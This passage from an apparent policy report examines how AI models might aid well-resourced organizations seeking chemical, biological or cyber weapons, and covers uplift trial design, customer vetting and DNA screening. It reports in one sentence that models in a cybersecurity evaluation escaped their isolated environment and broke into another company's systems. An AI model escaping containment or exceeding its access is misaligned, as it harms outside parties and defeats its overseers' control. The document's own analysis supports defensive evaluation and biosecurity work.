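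A loose collective of this kind resembles the criminal networks discussed earlier more than a company with a payroll. Its members do not seem to need much central organization, perhaps because each can use AI for work that once took several people. Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individual operators. It cites a hacktivist, separate financially motivated criminals, and a state espionage operator, who each sustained attacks on several victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

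If that is right, individuals may gain more than organizations in cyberattacks, because they start with the fewest staff. An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, whereas in biology or chemistry it mostly gives advice that people have to follow in a laboratory. The claim that AI matters most for the middle tier could therefore be true only for physical weapons and not for hacking.

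States have also benefited from AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and automated much of its work. Human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the automated procedures. AI can therefore speed up even an operation that already has skill and state support.

These cases are better evidence of use than of uplift in the strict sense. Anthropic's investigators look at how AI changed an operation's speed, scale and depth, and they have to judge what the same people could have done without it. The cases also involved less capable models than the recent team tests. Nearly all the misuse involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was an illicit attempt to distill it, which means training another model on its answers.

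The biology cases involved people with much more expertise than the novices in most threat models. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes them as several scientists and state-backed research groups. The state-backed groups may fall outside the middle tier, depending on who directed their work. The scientists might belong to that tier if they worked for an independent organization. Otherwise, they were individuals or part of a state.

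The title of Leong's CBS News article, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, goes further than the evidence. According to the article, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording describes what the research might make possible without specifying its purpose.

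Intent is hard to judge in such cases because much of biology is dual use. A researcher trying to treat a dangerous disease may ask the same questions as one trying to spread it, and a government laboratory may describe either project as defense. If the user is a real scientist, a legitimate purpose is more likely, but the user could also do more with the answers.

Developers would also have trouble judging what a company intends. At Imhausen, specialists became suspicious partly because of the secrecy around the project, but a model's developer usually sees the technical questions and much less of their context. It may have good reason to block a user without ever learning what the user intended.

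## How evaluations could represent an organization

Most published trials have tested individuals or small teams, usually for hours or days. An organization has employees, a budget, advisers it can hire and months to work. To measure how much AI helps an organization, evaluators would have to give these resources to every team in a trial, including those working without the model.

### Staff, money and time

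A company's best alternative to a model may be a consultant. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that some comparison groups could use only a basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. If a company could have bought the same advice from a person, a trial that allows only internet searches will overstate how much the model helps. But an organization with something to hide may avoid hiring anyone, so evaluators have to judge both what help it could afford and what help it would risk using.

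The trials are also short. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave participants up to 13 hours for its longest tasks, and ten employees can put in that many hours in one morning. Real plots take far longer. Zhang cites a study of American terrorism cases that found more than 285 days of planning in about a quarter of the cases with usable dates.

In a trial lasting months, a team can fail, work out why and try again. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends measuring recovery from failure separately from finding information, planning, troubleshooting and physical work. A long trial also gives people time to learn how to use the model. One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete novice to gain little from AI at first but perhaps much more after six months of practice.

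Zhang suggests that tests of larger organizations should run over many sessions and divide the work among participants. Teammates then affect one another's results, so evaluators should randomly assign whole teams to work with or without the model and count each team as one result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the general rule of randomizing at the level where participants influence each other.

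Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes only if they see one another's work. Evaluators could let some teams talk freely and restrict others to their own part of the project, as Aum did. If the model helped the restricted teams more, that would support the idea that AI is especially useful to secretive organizations.

### Which actors to test

CSIS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on tests for particular types of actor. These tests would compare what novices, experts, organizations and states can each do with and without a model. Evaluators would name the harm, what the actor already has and which obstacle the model weakens. They would then report any change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required. They would also report which obstacles remain and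 whether the same ability helps defenders.

This would be far clearer than a label like "well-resourced". The four categories overlap, however, because a company can consist of novices or of experts. To find out what belonging to an organization adds, evaluators should test people of similar skill both alone and in organizations:

extra uplift for organizations = (organizations with the model − organizations without it) − (individuals with the model − individuals without it)

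Each term is a chance of success. A clearly positive result would be the most direct evidence so far that AI helps organizations more than individuals. No published trial has used this design with organizations that have budgets and premises.

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a TIME commentary, that safety work concentrates on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves terrorist groups and states "dangerously under-examined". They add that a test about pandemic viruses is of little use for assessing chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical work, so each needs its own test.

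They are still largely right about groups. Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published five months later, covered only lone attackers. The complaint about chemical weapons is now weaker, since both that trial and Anthropic's recent tests included them.

Hersman and Nelson also warn that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum worked in the opposite order, releasing what it hoped was a biological weapon three years before it turned to sarin. Separate chemical and biological tests would be useful even if the warning is wrong, because a chemical attack is worth preventing in itself.

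An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) makes a similar complaint. It praises the attention given to mass-destruction threats but points to ways people have already used AI, including Boko Haram's work on explosives and a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025. Developers could reasonably test for such uses too, though the results would have little bearing on thresholds for catastrophic harm.

### What result should count

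A proposal from June 2026 would add warning levels between developers' existing thresholds. It argues that the current thresholds create an uneven burden of proof. A developer needs evidence that a model can help with nearly all of a weapons project to conclude that it has crossed a threshold, but only has to point to one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. Since nobody can ethically test the whole project, the evidence will nearly always seem incomplete.

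Warning levels would depend on what a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes or how often people have to correct the model. The developer would decide in advance which results trigger stronger safeguards. This approach suits the middle tier well, because an organization that already has money, staff and premises may need help with only one or two obstacles. A model that greatly sped up a team's work could reach a warning level while staying below CB-2.

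Defining the levels is the hard part, and the proposal leaves it to experts. Time savings depend heavily on the task, so a developer would have to test successive models on the same task. A level that is too easy to reach would restrict legitimate researchers for little benefit. An obstacle that stops a militia without scientists may not stop a biotechnology startup, so each level should specify the actor it applies to.

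Amazon's researchers set their criteria beforehand, including a test of statistical significance. Such a test works with hundreds of participants, but a trial with a handful of teams could easily miss a large effect, and a developer might then mistake a non-significant result for evidence of safety.

### Cost and sample size

Suppose 20% of organizations succeed at a task without a model and 40% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 80 teams in each group, or 1,600 people if each team had ten members. If they worked for six months at $100,000 a year each, wages alone would cost $80 million, which is more than Aum's estimated spending on its weapons programs.

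*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would raise the requirement to about 135 teams in each group. The median trial Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants, enough for 11 such teams. Recruitment is also difficult. Amazon's researchers had to invite more than 7,000 people to find their 527 beginners, who worked for only a day or two.

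These figures rule out a full organization-level trial for every new model, but cheaper studies can still be informative. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe a pilot with ten participants at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. They concluded that such studies should give up on statistical power and aim for a detailed record of where people get stuck and how they use the model. This is sensible advice for finding obstacles, but it is less helpful for estimating how much a model raises an organization's chance of success, because a few detailed stories could come from unusually good or bad teams.

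Evaluators can also compare a team's work before and after it gets access to the model. In Amazon's trial, some participants wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. In a project that lasts for months, teams would improve a lot through practice alone, so evaluators would need comparison teams that keep working without the model.

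Evaluations could also study real companies, which have their own staff and money. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers rarely take advantage of staged product releases. If a developer gave biotechnology companies access to a new model at different times, researchers could compare the progress of early and late companies on their ordinary work. The order of access would have to depend on something unrelated to the companies' ability, such as server capacity, because the model would look better than it was if the most capable companies got it first.

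### Harmless tasks

A trial should not produce a weapon, and even a detailed plan for a weapon can be dangerous. Los Alamos used a harmless task that is common in biological research. Romero-Severson and colleagues say such a task should be, in order of importance, safe, too hard for most people without AI, similar to what the imagined attacker would do, divisible into separate parts, and possible to score objectively.

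The researchers' own task was too easy, since people without AI mostly managed it with some help. A task for an organization would be harder to choose, because a team with money and a consultant can do much more without AI. The researchers suggest making a task harder with time limits or incomplete supplies. Incomplete supplies would suit a test of a secretive organization, which often has to work with whatever equipment it can get.

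In an early version of the Los Alamos test, volunteers used a model that accepted video and audio, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on devices that had none. A company with unusual or second-hand equipment might get similarly useless advice, so a trial in a well-stocked university laboratory could overstate how much the model would help it.

A team can finish a harmless task, so anyone can check whether the product passes a test, while experts who grade a weapons plan have to guess whether it would succeed. But success at a harmless task may not carry over to a weapon. One of the interviewees made a related point, that a trial finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on others.

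Testing an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks can itself cause damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS concludes that safe tests should not try to reproduce real networks or laboratories perfectly, and that evaluators should state the resulting limits along with the scores.

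### Secret knowledge and outside checks

Hersman and Nelson think AI companies lack the classified intelligence they need to understand hostile groups, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearances work with both. Such partnerships would probably be most valuable for estimating how many organizations want to cause mass harm, which is hard to learn from public sources. A basic profile of an organization requires less classified information, since court records, interviews and UN investigations already describe the budgets and staff of several middle-tier groups.

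Government testing makes it harder for outsiders to check the results. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of them because of security or commercial concerns. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the harmless task and the results, and let cleared specialists judge in private how closely the task resembles a weapons project. The specialists should do this before the trial, so that they can't dismiss the task afterward because they dislike the result.

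Zhang proposes that an outside body check whether developers have described their imagined attackers fully and tested accordingly. The body would also keep a public registry of attacker profiles, each dated before the results came in, which would make it hard for a developer to change the profile to suit the outcome. But a developer could pass every audit while testing only lone novices, so the auditors should also be able to say that an important actor is missing. Zhang's worked examples are a lone graduate researcher and a criminal group of five, neither of which is a middle-tier organization.

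CSIS wants government agencies that buy advanced models to require repeated evaluations, and wants Congress to pay for secure facilities and access for independent evaluators. An agency can set conditions on what it buys without waiting for a new law. But those conditions don't apply to developers that don't sell to the agency, and these may include foreign companies that release open-weight models.

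### Models that change during a trial

A developer could release a newer version of a model before a six-month trial of the old one ends. A model can also change while keeping its name. One interviewed researcher noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model, and could no longer access the earlier version.

Developers can solve the second problem by keeping a fixed version available to researchers, but the results will still be out of date by the time a long trial ends. Long trials may therefore be most useful for calibrating shorter ones. If teams' results after two weeks predicted their results after six months, evaluators could run only the two-week version on later models. Old results also stay relevant for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it. But a developer would still need results before deciding whether to release such a model.

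Over several months, members of the comparison group may also be tempted to use AI secretly. The interviewees suggested giving them restricted computers and, after the trial, a chance to admit to cheating without penalty.

### A profile of a fictional company

The following profile describes a fictional tile manufacturer whose owners would take on illegal work for enough money. It does not specify the illegal work. The test teams instead try to develop a compostable packaging film, which is harmless and outside the company's expertise.

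| Element | Fictional company | Each test team |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $2 million for a year, half of it for wages | $500,000 for three months, half of it for wages |
| Staff | 40 employees, ten of whom work on the project | Ten people with similar jobs and education |
| Expertise | Two recent science graduates from other fields | The same |
| Premises | A workshop, a warehouse and a small laboratory | A supervised workshop and laboratory |
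| Motive | A large fee from a customer | A cash bonus for success |
| Secrecy | Only three managers know the purpose | Most members see only their own part of the work |
| Outside advice | One consultant whom the owners trust | 40 hours with a hired consultant |
| Comparison | The company without the new model | Eight teams have the internet and a current open-weight model; eight others also have the new model |
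| Stopping rule | The owners give up after a year, or earlier if the money runs out or an employee threatens to report them | A team stops when its film meets a published standard, its money runs out or three months have passed |

In Zhang's scheme, the company would be in the highest class for time, the second highest for money and infrastructure, and the second lowest for knowledge of the field. Its organizational capacity is harder to classify, because Zhang's classes depend partly on headcount and only 10 of the company's 40 employees work on the project. Ten is the better number to use, since the owners cannot involve the other 30 without telling them something about the project.

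A safety supervisor could stop any team immediately. Otherwise, the organizers would wait until the end of the trial to compare the two groups, because ending it as soon as the model seemed to help would produce more false alarms.

The whole trial would cost about $8 million and involve 160 people. Even so, if one of the eight comparison teams succeeded, at least six of the eight teams with the new model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The organizers should therefore divide the project into stages and record how far each team gets. A team that failed a stage could receive a ready-made sample and continue, which would show whether the model helped in later stages. The organizers would still count that team's project as a failure.

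The developer could commit to a warning level before the trial. For example, it could promise to restrict the relevant abilities and pay for a larger trial if teams with the new model completed at least one more stage on average without a ready-made sample. The one-stage threshold is arbitrary, but a developer that announced it beforehand could not decide afterward that the result was too small to matter.

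The bonus gives test teams the owners' financial motive but not their fear of prison, because the teams know that nobody will raid the workshop. There is no reason for a model to refuse a question about packaging, so evaluators would also need a separate test of whether such a company could get dangerous help despite the model's safeguards.

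## Customer checks by AI providers and by suppliers of materials

The fictional tile manufacturer could not finish an illegal project alone. Its staff would probably ask an AI model questions and would have to order materials and equipment. Each provider and supplier can ask who the customer is and what it wants the product for. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they are used mainly to stop money laundering and fraud. They work best against customers who have to lie about who they are. An organization with real premises, staff and registration can tell the truth about them and may need to hide only its plans.

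### What each step can establish

To confirm a customer's identity, a provider compares the customer's name, address and registration with official records and checks that the applicant works there. These checks keep out fake companies and impostors, and they give investigators a starting point if the customer later causes harm. But they establish only that the organization exists, and Imhausen-Chemie, the West German company that helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant, could have passed them as easily as its honest competitors.

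The beneficial owner is often harder to find. US law defines this as anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company or has substantial control over it. The owner's name may show that a new company belongs to someone under sanctions, or that two apparently unrelated customers have the same owner. Identifying the owner is the best step for exposing front companies like Aum's. It reveals much less about an established business whose owners have clean records, or about a militia, which has commanders rather than registered owners.

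US records of who owns companies have become less complete. A 2021 law, the Corporate Transparency Act, would have required more than 30 million companies, most of them small, to report their owners to the Treasury Department. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

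The change matters less for customer checks than it might seem, because the register was never public and an AI company or a chemical seller could not have searched it. The law already exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in US sales and a US office, which describes much of the richer part of the middle tier. The change mainly hurts investigators, who could otherwise have quickly looked up the owner of a small company. Britain, by contrast, publishes a register of the people who control its companies.

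A customer's unverified statement of purpose is weak evidence by itself, but the provider can compare it with what the customer later does. A false statement may also be grounds for ending a contract or bringing charges. Asking customers about their purpose can also reveal dangerous work by people who mean no harm. Anthropic, for example, reviews applications to its AI for Science program for biosecurity concerns before awarding researchers credits to use its models.

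For much of the middle tier, the most informative step is to compare a customer's stated purpose with what the organization does. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to have a biology research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. A request for advanced help with viruses would need explaining if it came from a tile manufacturer, but not if it came from a biotechnology startup. This step is therefore weakest for the kind of organization that, judging by the team tests, may gain most from AI. A mismatch also does not prove bad intent, because companies often enter new fields, and a tile manufacturer that really wanted to make compostable packaging would show the same mismatch.

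Monitoring has to continue after approval, because owners, employees and plans change and thieves sometimes take over honest customers' accounts. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks. A provider that serves a whole organization may see more of a secret project than most employees do. But it sees only questions and answers, not the physical work, and in dual-use fields the same question can come from a legitimate project or a harmful one.

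When a customer looks suspicious, an AI company can close the account, but it can't search a warehouse, question employees or obtain bank records. It can report the customer to people with the power to do so. A report doesn't establish guilt, and a vague one may not lead to action for a long time. German prosecutors opened a formal case on Imhausen three and a half years after the first tip.

### Access to AI models

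AI companies increasingly offer the public restricted versions of their best models and reserve some biology and cyber functions for vetted customers. Anthropic does this with its Fable and Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams can apply for fuller access through separate verification programs. The program for security teams also unlocks advanced cyber functions in some other Anthropic models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such arrangements as exempting trusted users from the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges.

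Making the restricted version the default makes sense because KYC can establish so little. A company that opens an ordinary account gets the filters even if Anthropic knows nothing about its owners. It has to explain itself only if it wants more access, so Anthropic applies its closest scrutiny to a fairly small number of applicants.

OpenAI has several comparable programs. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, its specialized biology model, for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve access for organizations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's *Request access* adds that rejected applicants may become eligible later. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related program for vetted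 developers and governments that are building defenses against biological threats.

Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's mainline models. Applicants must show who they are, which organization they belong to, and that they may apply on its behalf. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time. The organization also promises to maintain internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of suspecting that anyone has misused its access. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion.

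These terms could help an honest employer catch a malicious insider. If the managers are involved in the project, the people who agreed to the terms would be the ones breaking them, and the terms would mostly help afterward, by giving OpenAI clear grounds to end the company's access.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still blocks help with weaponization. An organization that wrongly passed the checks would therefore get more detailed answers, but not everything the model could provide.

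Both companies also monitor customers after granting access. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays in the customer's own systems. Contractors can also have access to models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found in 2026 that some contractors' access had lacked some of its usual safeguards, and it has since closed the gap.

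### Models that anyone can download

None of these checks apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The developer has no account to verify, monitor or close, and can't recall the model or add a safeguard later. Users can also change how the model behaves by training it further. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, which most individuals do not have but a middle-tier organization could afford.

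The developer therefore has to make its decisions before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, including in versions its staff have deliberately trained to be harmful, since a determined organization might do the same. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these fell short of its High threshold. A developer can also leave dangerous specialist material out of the training data, though this makes the model less useful to legitimate specialists and may not be a permanent barrier.

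Alternatively, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service and see how people try to misuse it before deciding whether to release the weights. It could also release a general model and keep the most dangerous abilities in a separate model that only vetted users can access.

Vetting customers adds protection only where a provider's hosted model gives more help than open-weight models, which a refused customer could use instead, and the hosted model's lead may not last. Checks on physical supplies don't have this limit, because an organization has to obtain materials whichever model it uses. CSIS recommends that safeguards protect the specific barrier that AI is weakening, which for biology includes screening customers and orders at companies that make DNA.

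### Chemicals and exports

Chemical sellers have had duties of this kind for much longer than AI companies, mostly for substances on official lists. In the United States, companies that sell listed drug precursors must identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. In the European Union, a seller of restricted explosives ingredients must ask each business customer for proof of identity, its line of business and the intended use, and must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. These steps make up most of the KYC sequence, and small distributors must follow them as well as large ones.

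When substances are on a list, a seller knows exactly when it has to ask questions. But governments tend to add substances after someone has misused them, and ordinary industrial chemicals are far too numerous and too widely used to list. For most of these chemicals, company policy largely determines how carefully a seller checks its customers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons in nearly every country. It binds governments, which apply its requirements to companies through national law. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how much use they have outside weapons. Companies that work with more than set amounts of these chemicals must report it to their government, which sends the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit a selection of the declared sites to check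 that the chemicals are used for peaceful purposes.

Governments designed this system mainly to show one another that their chemical industries were not supplying secret state programs. Inspectors visit companies that have declared themselves, so they are unlikely to come across a sect or a militia. The convention's rules on criminal law probably matter more for the middle tier. They cover any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, and each member must outlaw such weapons for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. Japan had no such law when Aum was making sarin, and West Germany had none that covered engineers who helped build a poison gas factory in Libya.

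Export licensing adds a check when goods cross a border. More than 40 governments coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods through the Australia Group, which formed in 1985 after Iraq used poison gas. Many also have catch-all rules, which require a license even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows the buyer wants them for a chemical or biological weapon. Imhausen could sell its know-how without a license, but US and EU rules now also cover technical help with these weapons.

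Officials reviewing an export license application can check the buyer against intelligence that no seller has. This makes export licensing one of the few checks that can go beyond what an organization says about itself. Its main limit is that it doesn't cover sales within a country.

Governments have begun to apply export controls to AI models too. In 2026, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations after the US government lifted its controls on the model. Licensing a model raises an unfamiliar problem, because a customer can put it to new uses long after officials approve the original one.

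### Synthetic DNA

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can check the order as well as the customer. They compare the requested sequence with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and ask the customer to explain any match. The comparison doesn't depend on the customer's honesty, so it is probably the stronger check on an organization with good legal cover. The customer check then helps the supplier decide whether the explanation is believable.

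Private companies developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites a 2006 case in which a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting.

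Binding US rules have taken much longer. In April 2024 the White House published a framework that made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to the health department (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). It was to take effect in stages in 2025 and 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline by 15 months, during which buyers and suppliers were unsure which rules would apply.

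The replacement came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers once the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must send all but the shortest orders through screening services that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who is buying, alert the authorities to suspicious orders and keep their records for at least eight years. That is longer than Aum's entire weapons effort lasted, so investigators could use the records to reconstruct what a similar group had bought.

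The old framework relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations that they complied. NIST will now test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). A benchtop synthesis machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

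For the middle tier, the policy's obvious weakness is that it covers only organizations that take federal research money. A cartel, a sect or a private company funds its own work. As one measure of the gap, *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that about 25% of US research on human pathogens is not federally funded. Most of the universities that the policy covers already have biosafety officers and reputations to protect, so the strictest duties fall on some of the least worrying customers.

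The policy may still lead to screening of orders it doesn't cover, because a supplier that serves both universities and private buyers might find it simpler to screen everyone. Before the new policy came out, Mehta and Hopkins estimated that US buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They argued that a US screening requirement could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. The one-half estimate fits a rule for the entire US market better than one for federally funded buyers.

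Other governments are at different stages. The table combines the comparison by Mehta and Hopkins with NTI's account of the US policy.

| Place | Status in late 2026 | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued, in full effect from October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists |
| European Union | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue |
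| United Kingdom | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody; screening is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over unrelated provisions | Private suppliers, if the bill passes |
| China | No national policy | Nobody, though some large suppliers say they screen |

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. The share of orders screened is probably much higher, because this count gives small and large suppliers equal weight and some companies may screen without advertising it. But an organization needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the number of such suppliers matters as well as their sales.

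NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines in the US market, whoever the customer is. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation, partly because firms that pay for screening now compete with firms that don't. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed in June, also calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. For the middle tier, covering every seller and customer would probably do more good than any refinement of the rules for universities.

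### Costs and false alarms

Nearly everyone who asks for advanced help with biology, or orders DNA, has a legitimate reason. Suppose 100,000 organizations apply for access and ten of them want to cause mass harm. If a check flags 90% of the dangerous applicants and 1% of the others, it flags nine dangerous organizations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A provider that rejected every flagged applicant would turn away all of those harmless organizations, and one that investigated every flagged applicant would need a large staff.

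Real error rates are hard to find. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from banned users and reversed roughly 1,700 of those bans, or 3%. The bans were for all kinds of reasons, not just biology. The low rate could mean that most bans were right or that reviewers seldom overrule the original decision.

The restrictions seem to hinder most scientists only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's restricted Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, its less restricted counterpart. But an average can obscure larger effects on some researchers. Those who work on dangerous viruses may run into the filters every day, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. Virus researchers are also among the people society most needs in an epidemic, which is a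 good reason to offer exemptions rather than impose a uniform ban.

Small organizations have a harder time getting those exemptions. A university can easily name someone to handle insider threats and divide sensitive duties among several people, but a startup with a dozen scientists may not be able to do either, even if its work is more valuable. Checks that rely on reputation also favor famous institutions, and may shut out good laboratories in countries whose records a US company can't easily verify. OpenAI could reduce this problem by accepting simpler controls from small teams and monitoring them more closely.

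DNA suppliers have a similar problem. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can absorb the costs of regulation and might shape the rules to suit themselves. They favor public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier can buy screening rather than build its own system. They also note that export rules, which mostly rely on lists, are not well aligned with DNA screening, so suppliers have to work out how to follow both.

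Universities and the government will have to do much of the work. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new US policy, quotes two American scientists who welcome it but worry about resources. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to give biosafety officers an enormous amount of extra work. Drew Endy of Stanford points out that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. If the money doesn't arrive, the new system could go back to relying on suppliers' own declarations.

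Customer checks also put privacy at risk. A company's prompts and DNA orders can reveal discoveries it has not yet published or patented, and the records that suppliers keep for eight years are worth stealing. Anthropic plans to monitor data inside the customer's own systems, which partly addresses this risk. This arrangement seems good for a law-abiding drug company, but it leaves the evidence in the customer's hands, which is less attractive when the provider has reason to distrust the customer. The provider would then at least need to receive alerts that the customer could not alter.

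Outsiders also need to know whether the checks work, but publishing too much detail would help people evade them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio would count as success by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily, and nobody could readily tell which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Because of this last aim, the public would have to rely on testers who publish overall results but keep the details private.

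### Sharing warnings

Each provider sees only part of what an organization does. An AI company might see odd questions, a chemical seller an odd order, and a bank an odd payment. Any one of these might have an innocent explanation, but together they could be much more suspicious.

A second source might help narrow the search. Suppose the 100,000 organizations in the earlier illustration also order from a supplier whose check has the same error rates, and that the two checks' errors are independent. Both would flag about eight of the ten dangerous organizations, but only about ten harmless ones. Someone who compared the lists would have around 18 organizations to investigate first, and nearly half of them would be dangerous.

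Real checks would not be fully independent, because a small laboratory in an unusual field might look suspicious to everyone. In the worst case, both checks would flag the same 1,000 harmless organizations, and comparing the lists would achieve almost nothing. Sharing is most useful when the organizations involved have different information, so an AI company and a DNA supplier are a better combination than two AI companies that ask applicants the same questions.

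Anthropic already passes intelligence from its misuse investigations to authorities and industry partners when it considers this appropriate. Under the new US policy, screening services will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could notice a pattern across several suppliers. CSIS argues that biology and nuclear security need mechanisms comparable to GOLD EAGLE, a US clearinghouse that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws with AI.

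Developers can also attach information to a model's output. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A DNA supplier that found the mark could be more confident about where a design came from. This would help with designs that don't resemble anything on a list of known dangers, which are a growing problem for list-based screening. The absence of a mark would prove little, though, because only some design tools would add one.

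Companies have reasons to keep quiet about suspicious customers. A customer might sue over a false accusation, and privacy law may restrict what a provider can disclose. US banks had the same worries, and the USA PATRIOT Act now protects them from lawsuits, under certain conditions, when they share suspicions of money laundering or terrorist financing with one another. Congress could offer AI companies and suppliers similar protection for warnings about weapons.

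Banking also shows how such a system can be overloaded. US financial businesses, from banks to casinos, file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. AI companies and DNA suppliers would probably do better to share a few specific warnings, each with a reason and an expiry date.

If an AI company rejected a startup by mistake and warned DNA suppliers about it, the startup might find that none of them would sell to it, and might never learn why. Telling every flagged customer would alert the guilty ones, so an independent official could review warnings in secret and withdraw mistaken ones. A warning should also prompt the next supplier to look more closely rather than refuse automatically.

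Sharing information about suspicious customers is harder across borders. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can prevent it, even though an organization may place orders in both countries. They suggest that market access can partly substitute for diplomacy, because Chinese suppliers that want to sell to Americans have a reason to screen their customers. More suppliers would then follow a similar standard, but a supplier in one country still would not know what a supplier in the other had noticed.

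Someone must also have the authority to act on warnings. Japanese police had linked suspicious chemical purchases to an affiliate of Aum about seven months before the subway attack, but were still preparing a raid when the attack happened. An office that received warnings from AI companies and suppliers would need the power to inspect an organization's premises, or an agreement with an agency that could do so within days.
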